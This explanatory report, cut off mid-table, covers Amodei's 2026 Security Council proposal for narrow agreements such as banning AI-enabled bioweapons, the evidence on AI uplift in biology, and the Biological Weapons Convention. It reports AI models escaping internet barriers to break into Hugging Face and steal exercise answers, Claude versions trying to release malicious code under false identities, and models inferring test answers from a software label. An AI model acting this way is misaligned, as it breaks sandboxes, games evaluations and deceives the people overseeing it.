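# Amodei's call for a Security Council-backed ban on AI-enabled bioweapons

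## What Amodei asked the Security Council to do

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of advanced AI. He proposed that states start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also made two broader proposals, one on evaluating AI systems and verifying commitments, and the other on common testing standards and incident reporting. One headline presented the example as a request for the Council itself to back a ban, which goes further than the accounts of the speech support.

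A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin of the kind living things produce, prepared or spread to harm people, animals or crops. The term usually also covers the equipment for spreading it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile such weapons. The Washington Times (2025) put the membership at 189 states. Amodei's example concerns a new way to obtain these already banned weapons, in which an AI system helps a person or government with the biology.

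The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a resolution. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can make decisions that all UN members must carry out, a power the General Assembly largely lacks.

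People from outside government speak at the Security Council as briefers. The Council's rules of procedure let it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, but a briefer cannot vote or submit a draft resolution. A state without a seat may submit one when it takes part in a discussion, but a Council member must request the vote. A government would therefore have to draft whatever Amodei was asking for and submit it in its own name.

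### The meeting of 23 September

France held the Council's rotating monthly presidency and used it to call a ministerial-level briefing while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the briefing. Its theme was "Artificial Intelligence and International Security", according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

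A month later, in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Barrot wrote that he had called the meeting because of serious accidents over the summer with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both promised to make their models more secure. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. Several versions of Claude, also supposedly without internet access, entered a company's infrastructure and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot added that it would be naive to assume governments had heard about every such case.

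*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Hugging Face's forensic timeline of about 17,600 actions by the OpenAI agents over five days. It also cites four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached outside parties' real systems during tests.

All of these were computer break-ins and none involved biology, so Amodei's example addressed a different danger from the one that had prompted the meeting. France's argument for bringing AI before the Council covered both. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and hostile uses) easier to get in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. By that reasoning, a bioweapons agreement belongs on the Council's agenda as much as a runaway agent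 does.

The briefing was the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, and the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University. The Council had discussed AI before. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists a first formal meeting under the British presidency in July 2023 and a second, which the United States convened, in December 2024. South Korea held the main event of its presidency on AI in September 2025.

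Amodei was the third of four briefers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, spoke first, followed by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, spoke last. A French official had given The Brussels Times this order the day before and said that Amodei and Delangue would take part remotely (*AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026).

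All four wanted better disclosure of AI incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, suggested compulsory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an AI agent did. In Xinhua's account, only Amodei named a weapon that states should agree to keep AI away from.

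Two of the briefers also addressed distrust of such warnings. Bengio acknowledged that many people see the companies' alarm as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the behaviour in question. Delangue warned against letting fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery drive decisions about the technology, though as far as Xinhua's summary shows, he did not direct this at the bioweapons proposal. He also argued for more open-source AI, to spread capabilities among more people and countries. Any ban on one use of AI would have to deal with models that anyone can download.

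### The three proposals

Amodei called AI the most important global security issue. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he began his argument with the speed of AI progress. Four years earlier, AI could barely write a line of code, and by September 2026 it was writing most of the code at Anthropic. He argued that if progress continued for another year or two, perhaps less, AI would amount to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre.

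He then named two main risks. People could misuse AI, for example if bioterrorists used it to build a weapon, and models could advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. He said both risks were serious enough for the Security Council and should not be left to economic or technology ministries alone. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI managed poorly "could be a risk to humanity as a whole".

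The hopeful part of the speech also drew on biology. On the same day, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system with features like those of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Amodei described the finding as preliminary and said it might lead to a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy. He was therefore asking states to forbid one kind of AI-assisted biology while recommending another in the same speech. A rule would be hard to draft because it would have to prohibit weapons work without also blocking research of this kind.

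Xinhua has the fullest account of what he proposed, and lists three areas for cooperation.

The first was "narrow agreements that all countries can support". The bioweapons prohibition follows the words "such as", and is the only example Xinhua mentions. It is an appealing place to start because nearly every state has already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so a government gives up little by promising not to make them with AI, and would find it awkward to refuse. One could object, for the same reason, that the promise would add little to the law.

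His second proposal was for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and check that other states were keeping their commitments. These systems would give the first proposal some force, because a promise not to use AI for weapons work covers activity inside laboratories and data centres, which other states have no obvious way to observe. The press accounts do not describe how he thought the checks would work.

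Third, Amodei asked for common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss-of-control risks, and a system for notifying other states of AI incidents significant to global security. According to Stanciuc, Amodei told the Council that Anthropic tests each of its models for dangerous capabilities, including biological and cyber ones, and publishes its risk reports. Common standards would make such results comparable between companies and countries.

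The notification system was the closest of the three to existing diplomacy. In the days before the meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China had discussed a possible "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October, the Center on International Cooperation had written of a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents. Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press mentions similar talks on the bioweapons prohibition.

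### What the accounts of the request agree on

The Associated Press, Xinhua and The Next Web each word Amodei's request differently. The AP report is Borenstein and Peltz (2026), *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, and The Next Web is the technology site that published both of Stanciuc's articles.

| Account | Whom Amodei was asking | What he was asking for |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | "all countries" | narrow agreements, "such as prohibiting the use of AI to develop biological weapons" |
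| Borenstein and Peltz | "the nations of the world" | agreement "on not letting AI build biological weapons" |
| Stanciuc, opening sentence | the Security Council | a start with narrow agreements, such as "a ban on using it to make biological weapons" |
| Stanciuc, headline | the Security Council | that it "back a ban on AI bioweapons" |

Xinhua and Stanciuc's opening sentence both present the prohibition as an example. The Associated Press version omits "such as" and makes the prohibition a separate request. The headline omits the narrow agreements and gives the Council a specific task, backing a ban, that none of the fuller wordings includes. It is a fair short summary of the most newsworthy part of the speech, but poor evidence of what Amodei wanted the Council to adopt.

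The Council's role in the plan appears in the reporting as well as in a headline. Borenstein and Peltz also report that Amodei and Altman both said the countries of the world, through the Security Council, have to set safeguards of some kind. But they describe those safeguards as controls to stop the technology from becoming too powerful to rein in, and they report the bioweapons agreement separately, as something for nations to agree on. Combining the two passages gives a Council-backed ban on AI bioweapons. Amodei may well have meant that, but the accounts do not show that he said it.

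The phrase "all countries can support" also doesn't quite fit a Council ban. The Council's fifteen members can vote to bind other states without their consent, whereas an agreement that every country supports suggests a treaty or a joint declaration, which the Council might at most endorse.

The reports also differ on what would be forbidden. A ban on *using* AI to develop a weapon applies to the user, while *not letting* AI build one sounds like a duty to prevent, which could extend to the companies that train models and the governments that supervise them. "Develop" also covers earlier work than "make" or "build." A lawyer drafting a ban would have to choose among these wordings, but all three reports are journalists' paraphrases of one spoken passage, so they aren't good evidence that Amodei chose one.

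Amodei's exact words would settle some of the uncertainty about what he asked for, but searches found neither a verbatim record of the 2026 meeting, which probably exists, nor a text of the speech from Anthropic. The UN Security Council has an official verbatim record of its December 2024 meeting on AI. For the 2025 debate, there is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), which the UN labels unofficial.

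No draft of the ban is publicly known either. Xinhua and the Associated Press mention no written proposal and no government that offered to sponsor one. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), omits the bioweapons idea and says only that all four briefers saw risks and regulatory challenges in AI's rapid development. The proposal is a spoken suggestion to the Council, made at a meeting where the United States opposed any new structure of global governance for AI.

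### Amodei's other appeals

On 12 September, eleven days before the briefing, Amodei published a call to pace the development of AI, and Stanciuc reports that he repeated it to the Council. He also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each release was safe. Pacing is far more divisive than a bioweapons ban. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause. Given that dispute, Amodei's advice to begin with something narrow looks like a judgement about what governments could agree on soon, and doesn't necessarily mean that he ranked bioweapons above loss of control.

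Amodei has also appealed to Congress about the biological risk. Hart, a reporter at The Verge, describes an open letter in which Amodei, Altman, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and others urge Congress to pass rules to close what they call an alarming biosecurity gap that could help set off a global pandemic. Congress can impose duties directly on American companies and penalize violations, whereas an international agreement would bind a company or laboratory only once its own government had written it into domestic law.

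## How AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and how strong the evidence is

How much a ban could prevent depends on how much AI can contribute to a biological weapon. Current systems can help with parts of the work, though which parts and how much depend on the kind of system and the person using it. Researchers have tested some of these combinations far better than others.

### Three kinds of help

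The most familiar help comes from general-purpose large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can explain a paper, search the literature, plan a project or suggest why an experiment failed. Novices have the most to learn from them, but trained biologists may get further because they ask better questions and notice more of the wrong answers. A state programme can hire people who already know the answers, so it probably gains time more than knowledge. An LLM doesn't provide any of these users with a laboratory, the starting materials or a means of delivery, and it doesn't give a novice the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires.

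Biological design tools are narrower than chatbots. They learn from data on proteins or genomes, predict how changing a molecule will alter its behaviour, and propose new molecules or genomes. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025), a briefing by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the field as advancing rapidly. Design tools mainly benefit specialists and state programmes, which can specify what they want, make the candidates and test them. A novice would hardly know how to use the output. The worry is that these tools could help create a new or altered agent, whereas chatbots mostly help with known ones. But a design remains a guess until someone makes and tests it, and an attacker would still have to produce and deliver the agent.

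An agent is an AI system that carries out a job in many steps, such as writing and running software, searching databases or ordering work from contract laboratories. It could operate a design tool for somebody who can't, or save a small team weeks of computing. A trained biologist with few colleagues probably gains most, because the agent supplies the missing labour and the biologist can check its work, whereas a state already has staff. A novice could in principle pay a laboratory to do some of the work, but the laboratory can refuse the order, and the novice would still have to judge whether the results were any good.

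AI agents can already reproduce much of the performance of biological AI models by rebuilding them from published papers. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested this ability, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, gives the results. A version of Astra without the usual training to refuse harmful requests reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

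### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task with an AI system, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. In a trial, researchers therefore give one group the model and a control group only ordinary tools, usually the internet, then score both groups on the same task. Random assignment makes the groups roughly alike at the start, and scorers who don't know which group a result came from can't favour either. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a harmless task that needs similar skills, or ask for a written plan.

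Researchers often report AI's effect as a ratio, which can sound more alarming than the success rates behind it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial so far. Of the novices who had only the internet, 6.6% finished the core tasks. At the upper end of the trial's 95% confidence interval, AI would multiply that rate by 2.62, to about 17%. Even then, about 83 novices in 100 would fail at exercises for which the researchers had supplied the laboratory and the materials. If, purely for illustration, one in ten of those who succeeded could also manage everything the trial left out, the success rate would be 0.66% without AI and 1.7% with it, and the ratio would still be 2.62.

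A low success rate can still be dangerous if many people try, or if one success could start an epidemic. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to judge how much laboratory uplift would increase the danger to the public. They predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They evidently expected much of the laboratory gain to be lost outside the lab, though a doubling of the outbreak risk is still substantial.

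### Virology questions and computer tasks

AI's clearest successes have come on written questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about troubleshooting experiments, some with an image to interpret, written and reviewed by PhD-level virologists. In the version OpenAI uses, each of the 322 questions has four to ten statements, and a respondent earns credit only by picking every true statement and no false one. Under that scoring, 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%.

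In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on test questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 58%, slightly below the 59% for the earlier Mythos 5. Top scores have barely moved since the spring. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, puts that April model at 57.4%. The test still shows that models know more practical virology than most virologists can recall, but it no longer helps much in judging which new model is more dangerous.

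The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test also excludes explicitly hazardous material, and that it measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end. A companion test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, is closer to the threat because it covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential as weapons. Astra did no better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 65.9% to Sol's 66.5%.

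*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet, on several sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on most of the problem sets that had an expert score. The models did better still when working alone, so the novices were not getting everything they could out of them.

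Those results differ sharply from those of the earliest trials. In 2024, studies by RAND and by OpenAI found no significant gain when people used the chatbots then available to plan attacks on paper. Those models are several generations old, so the findings are weak evidence about current ones.

### Novices at the bench

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested the same kind of user in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it between June and August 2025 with 153 people, most of them undergraduates and nearly all of them new to biology lab work. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from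 a known genetic sequence. The virus is commonly used in gene therapy and isn't known to cause disease. The models ran without the filters that normally block risky questions, so the trial measured how much AI could help novices without those filters.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the group that had the internet but no AI (6.6%).

Beyond the headline result, the AI group did somewhat better. At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis devised after the trial, and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this sort by about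 1.4. The estimate's range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

The chat logs partly explain why the gains were so modest. Models gave usable instructions for routine procedures, but for a task that required DNA analysis they often produced wrong sequences and reagents, errors a beginner would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

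The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect, and somewhat better evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a huge one.

The trial's other limits could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But the models are now more than a year old, a more practised user might have got more out of them, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, considers the trial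 alongside the computer-based study and calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to base the debate on empirical evidence. The two results are compatible, because AI can raise a novice's answers to an expert's standard without doing the same for the novice's laboratory work.

### What the developers' own tests found

OpenAI and Anthropic each test new models against two levels of danger, which they define similarly. A model reaches the lower level, which OpenAI calls High and Anthropic calls CB-1, if it gives real help to people with little or basic training who want to make a known weapon. It reaches OpenAI's upper level, Critical, if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. Anthropic's upper level, CB-2, applies when a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would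 otherwise have to recruit. Both companies treat their best models as having reached only the lower level.

Astra's results show how that division comes about. The first four tests below concern the High level, and the last four concern Critical.

| What OpenAI tested | Astra's score | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published lab methods | 41.4% | 54% |
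| Know-how that experts rarely write down | 63.3%, or 90% if refusals count as correct | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab methods | 48.4% | 36.4% |
| Predicting whether altered viral shells will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which cells a virus can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

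Astra passes three of the four tests of practical knowledge when refusals count as correct answers, and none of the four tests of design. On the viral shell test, it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. OpenAI set the design thresholds partly by surveying outside experts and calls them preliminary, so a score just below a threshold would not mean much, but most of Astra's design scores are well below.

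Tests of this sort can accidentally reveal information about the answers. OpenAI is retiring one in which a model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred from a label in the test software, which contained "single_true", that exactly one did.

Anthropic relies more on people. For Mythos 5.1, it asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the score for insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The reviewers found errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and figures for yield and dose that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge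 the model tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them forward. Anthropic also had some of its own science fellows try to design a novel or enhanced agent with the model's help, and raters found the resulting plans only marginally feasible.

In another exercise, biologists with PhDs each worked with someone skilled in using LLMs and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the teams with a plant disease specialist from those without one. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. That figure doesn't measure uplift, because no team worked without AI and people may misjudge what they could have done alone.

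*Section 2* describes a controlled trial of written work, in which biologists wrote plans for a virology task. The average score rose from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Plans written with its help contained 4.3 critical failures on average, down from 6.6 with an earlier Claude model, but that was still enough to make the average plan unlikely to work.

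Later models have changed this picture only slightly. On 22 September 2026, the day before Amodei spoke to the Security Council, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In one exercise from its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), participants worked with bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 13 of 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

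Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but fairly complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have met it. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic's assessment focuses on whether models can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate their work. Deciding whether a model can replace a rare specialist will always require some judgement, and at present the company that wants to release the model makes that judgement.

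### How serious the risk is now

The developers' classifications are the most quotable evidence that AI can already help people with little training make known weapons, but they are weaker evidence than they look because both companies adopted them as precautions. Such caution is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it doesn't prove the danger. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has conservatively treated recent models as if they did. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies might change its High rating for Astra. It took the same approach to ChatGPT agent in 2025, when it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

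The laboratory evidence favours the view that practical skill still limits complete novices. Hong and colleagues gave beginners a stocked laboratory and eight weeks, and almost all of them failed, with or without unfiltered AI models. They did not fail only because they lacked knowledge, and more correct answers would not have given them steady technique. Those who think the risk is already serious can argue that models have improved a great deal since, and that the computer-based study shows how quickly the knowledge barrier has fallen. A repeat with 2026 models could overturn the result, but until someone runs one, there is little direct evidence that a chatbot lets an untrained person make a pathogen.

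Obtaining materials is a less certain obstacle than it used to be. Companies that make DNA to order screen those orders, and SecureBio tests whether models can design orders that evade this screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the test's criteria for one pathogen out of ten, but Anthropic doubts that a passing design would necessarily work in biology. Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full credit on its own, more advanced version of the test, but expert reviewers were unsure that the answer would be practical. Both results give the companies a reason to improve screening, but neither shows that it has failed.

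The case for serious present risk is much stronger for people who already have training. They have the bench skills that the novices lacked, and they can catch model errors that a beginner would miss. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 earlier in 2026, it judged that the model without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and said its decision that the model fell below CB-2 was much less clear than earlier decisions. OpenAI has also used a model to improve a standard technique for joining pieces of DNA, the kind of improvement that only someone already working in a laboratory can use.

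In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several scientists and state-backed research groups had used Claude for potentially dangerous biological research (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). This is some sign that trained biologists are trying to build weapons with AI, but the article's headline is stronger than its own summary. Dangerous research isn't always weapons work, and use of a model doesn't show that the model made a difference. Help from AI would matter most for users like these, yet nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares trained biologists with and without it. Experts did find real limits in the models' judgement, which may be enough for now to keep a new kind of weapon out of reach, but those limits offer less protection against a competent team that wants to make a known weapon faster.

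## What the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already prohibits nearly every government from making a biological weapon with the help of AI, because it bans the weapon itself, whatever tools are used to make it. The treaty binds only states, and relies on each of them to control the companies and individuals within its reach.

### Who has joined

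*Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 states parties, which have formally joined the treaty and must obey it. They include all five permanent members of the Security Council, Iran and North Korea. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed the treaty but not ratified it. Under general treaty law, signatories must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but they don't have the detailed duties of a party.

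Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor joined the convention. UNODA's *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States* still shows eight such countries, but four of them, all island states, have since become parties. The latest, Comoros and Kiribati, became the 188th and 189th parties in 2025, according to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings.

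Egypt, Israel and Syria matter most among the eight states outside the treaty, because all three have long been central to disputes over weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists Egypt and Syria as participants without a say in decisions, and Israel as an applicant for observer status. No party has ever left the treaty, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), although a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

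### Article I bans weapons by their purpose

In Article I, the treaty's central promise, each party undertakes never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no preventive, protective or other peaceful justification. The promise also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

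The treaty has no list of forbidden germs or toxins. It instead judges them by purpose and quantity, a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known and also a licensed medicine. A clinic may keep a few vials of it, but a state that stored kilograms would struggle to give a peaceful reason. Because the rule depends on purpose, it already applies to organisms that nobody has thought of yet, and diplomats don't have to keep revising a list as biology advances.

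The criterion therefore works well for AI. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, describes how American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. That work is lawful because its purpose is peaceful. A state party that used the same method to design a virus for spreading disease among an enemy's population would break Article I, even though the treaty predates generative AI.

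The drawback is that outsiders can rarely see a purpose. Lewis recalls that people working on earlier controls even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. AI makes the difficulty worse in one respect, because the size of a stockpile can reveal a weapons programme, but a design on a computer has no quantity. Anyone who found one would have to infer its purpose from the circumstances, such as who ordered the work and whether the armed forces were preparing to deliver the result.

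Article I also contains a phrase that seems to cover AI-enabled weapons, "whatever their origin or method of production". On a strict reading, the phrase applies only to toxins, because a comma separates it from the biological agents earlier in the sentence. The parties removed this doubt at their 2011 Review Conference, a periodic meeting to examine how the treaty is working. They declared that Article I covers all agents and toxins, natural or artificial, regardless of their origin and method of production. The declaration includes components, so a state can't avoid the ban by storing the parts of a pathogen separately.

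It is less certain how early the ban begins. Article I forbids states to develop a weapon, but it doesn't mention research or define where research ends and development starts. A biologist who asks a model which mutations would help a virus evade immunity could be working on a vaccine or on the first stage of a weapon. If officials ordered the work for a weapon, the treaty would probably prohibit it even if no laboratory work had begun. But a government under suspicion could call the work research, and the treaty's text wouldn't settle the dispute.

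An AI model probably doesn't count as forbidden equipment. Article I covers equipment designed to *use* agents for hostile purposes, such as a spraying device. A general-purpose chatbot isn't designed for hostile purposes. Even a model that a military laboratory had trained to invent pathogens would help make an agent, not release one. Such a model would be strong evidence of an illegal programme, but states would need new wording to ban the model itself.

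### How the parties have dealt with new science

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972, before genetic engineering was a practical technique. The parties have never needed to rewrite Article I, because they have used Review Conferences to confirm that it applies to each new field. At the second conference, in 1986, they did this for microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology, according to the University of Bradford's *Lecture No 8* (2024). A later declaration, in the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document*, added molecular biology and applications of genome studies. By 2011 the wording applied Article I to all developments in the life sciences "and in other fields of science relevant to the Convention", which is broad enough to include computer science applied to biology.

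UNODA describes these statements, which don't amend the treaty, as additional understandings. Some interpret a provision, while others recommend how to carry it out. Under general treaty law, a later agreement among the parties about what their treaty means guides its interpretation. Such an agreement can confirm that Article I covers AI-designed pathogens, but it can't easily extend the states' obligations to companies.

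The parties adopt these declarations by consensus, so one objector can block them. According to the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), the most recent conference failed to agree on a declaration. That conference was in session when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next is due by the end of 2027. The parties have therefore not adopted any joint declaration on new science since chatbots became widely available, although the older, broader wording still covers them.

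*Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper written for a competition for the next generation of biosecurity specialists, argues that technology is outpacing the treaty's definition and creating an "accountability vacuum". It proposes extending the BWC to infrastructure harm and cyber-biothreats. The argument has some merit for attacks that involve no biological agent. For example, a hacker who spoiled a factory's vaccines could cause a great deal of disease, and Article I would not apply. But the existing definition clearly covers AI-designed pathogens, because they are still pathogens.

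### The 1925 Geneva Protocol and the missing word "use"

Article I does not forbid states to *use* biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare". The BWC banned the stages before use, so that states would have no biological weapons to use.

The Protocol covers only war, and some states joined with reservations that allowed them to retaliate in kind. The 2011 BWC Review Conference called such reservations "totally incompatible" with the BWC's absolute ban on having the weapons, and urged the states that still had them to withdraw them. The BWC does not explicitly prohibit use, but a state can hardly use a weapon without first acquiring one. The parties agreed in 1996 that use violates the BWC, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and they repeated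 the point in 2011.

Neither the BWC nor the Geneva Protocol makes an exception for weapons made with AI. Egypt, Israel and Syria are outside the BWC but have joined the Protocol. It bans the use of biological weapons in war but doesn't stop these states from developing them, with or without AI.

### Transfers, assistance and national law

Article III bans transfers more broadly than it bans assistance. A party must not transfer the agents, toxins, weapons and equipment covered by Article I to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. It also must not assist, encourage or induce states, groups of states or international organisations to make or acquire them, but this second ban does not mention individuals, companies or terrorist groups.

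UNODA summarises Article III as a promise not to help "anyone" acquire biological weapons, which is simpler and wider than the treaty text. The difference matters for AI because a chatbot provides advice rather than pathogens. The 2011 BWC Review Conference declared that Article III covers any recipient at the international, national or sub-national level, which plainly includes a terrorist cell that receives a pathogen. But the treaty uses "recipient" for transfers, so the declaration does not clearly extend the ban on assistance to helping the same cell.

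The treaty reaches non-state actors through Article IV, which requires each party to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the acts listed in Article I, within its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. A government can prohibit an act by passing a law, but preventing it also requires enforcing the law and perhaps supervising the people who could help to break it.

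The 2011 conference urged states to pass criminal laws, and to apply them to their nationals abroad where their constitutions allow. It referred to "natural or legal persons", which includes companies. It also called for security measures to keep pathogens from leaving laboratories without permission. But each state decides which measures are necessary, so one government could conclude that Article IV requires it to supervise AI developers, while another concludes that an ordinary weapons offence is enough.

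The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), a proposal now before the parties, has a paragraph on national measures against the intentional misuse of biology arising from "emerging and converging technologies". That phrase surely covers AI, but the paragraph doesn't mention AI or suggest what a government should require of a developer.

Article X, by contrast, gives parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and obliges them to make that exchange easier. The 2011 conference added that states should not use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers.

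Governments have argued for years about how to combine these promises. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that exporting countries want to keep control over what they sell, while importing countries object when exporters refuse them. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the question was still deeply contested after the August 2026 talks. AI could easily become part of this dispute if a new ban led American companies to withhold biological help from foreign scientists. Countries without leading AI developers could then complain that the ban violated the spirit of Article X. Their complaint would be reasonable where the work was peaceful, although Article X gives nobody a right to help with a weapon.

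### Three cases

The treaty's reach becomes clearer when one applies it to particular users of AI.

| Case | Covered directly by the BWC | Covered through national law | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state party designs a pathogen with AI for hostile use | Yes, under Article I | Not needed to establish the breach | When a digital design becomes development, and whether the work is really defensive |
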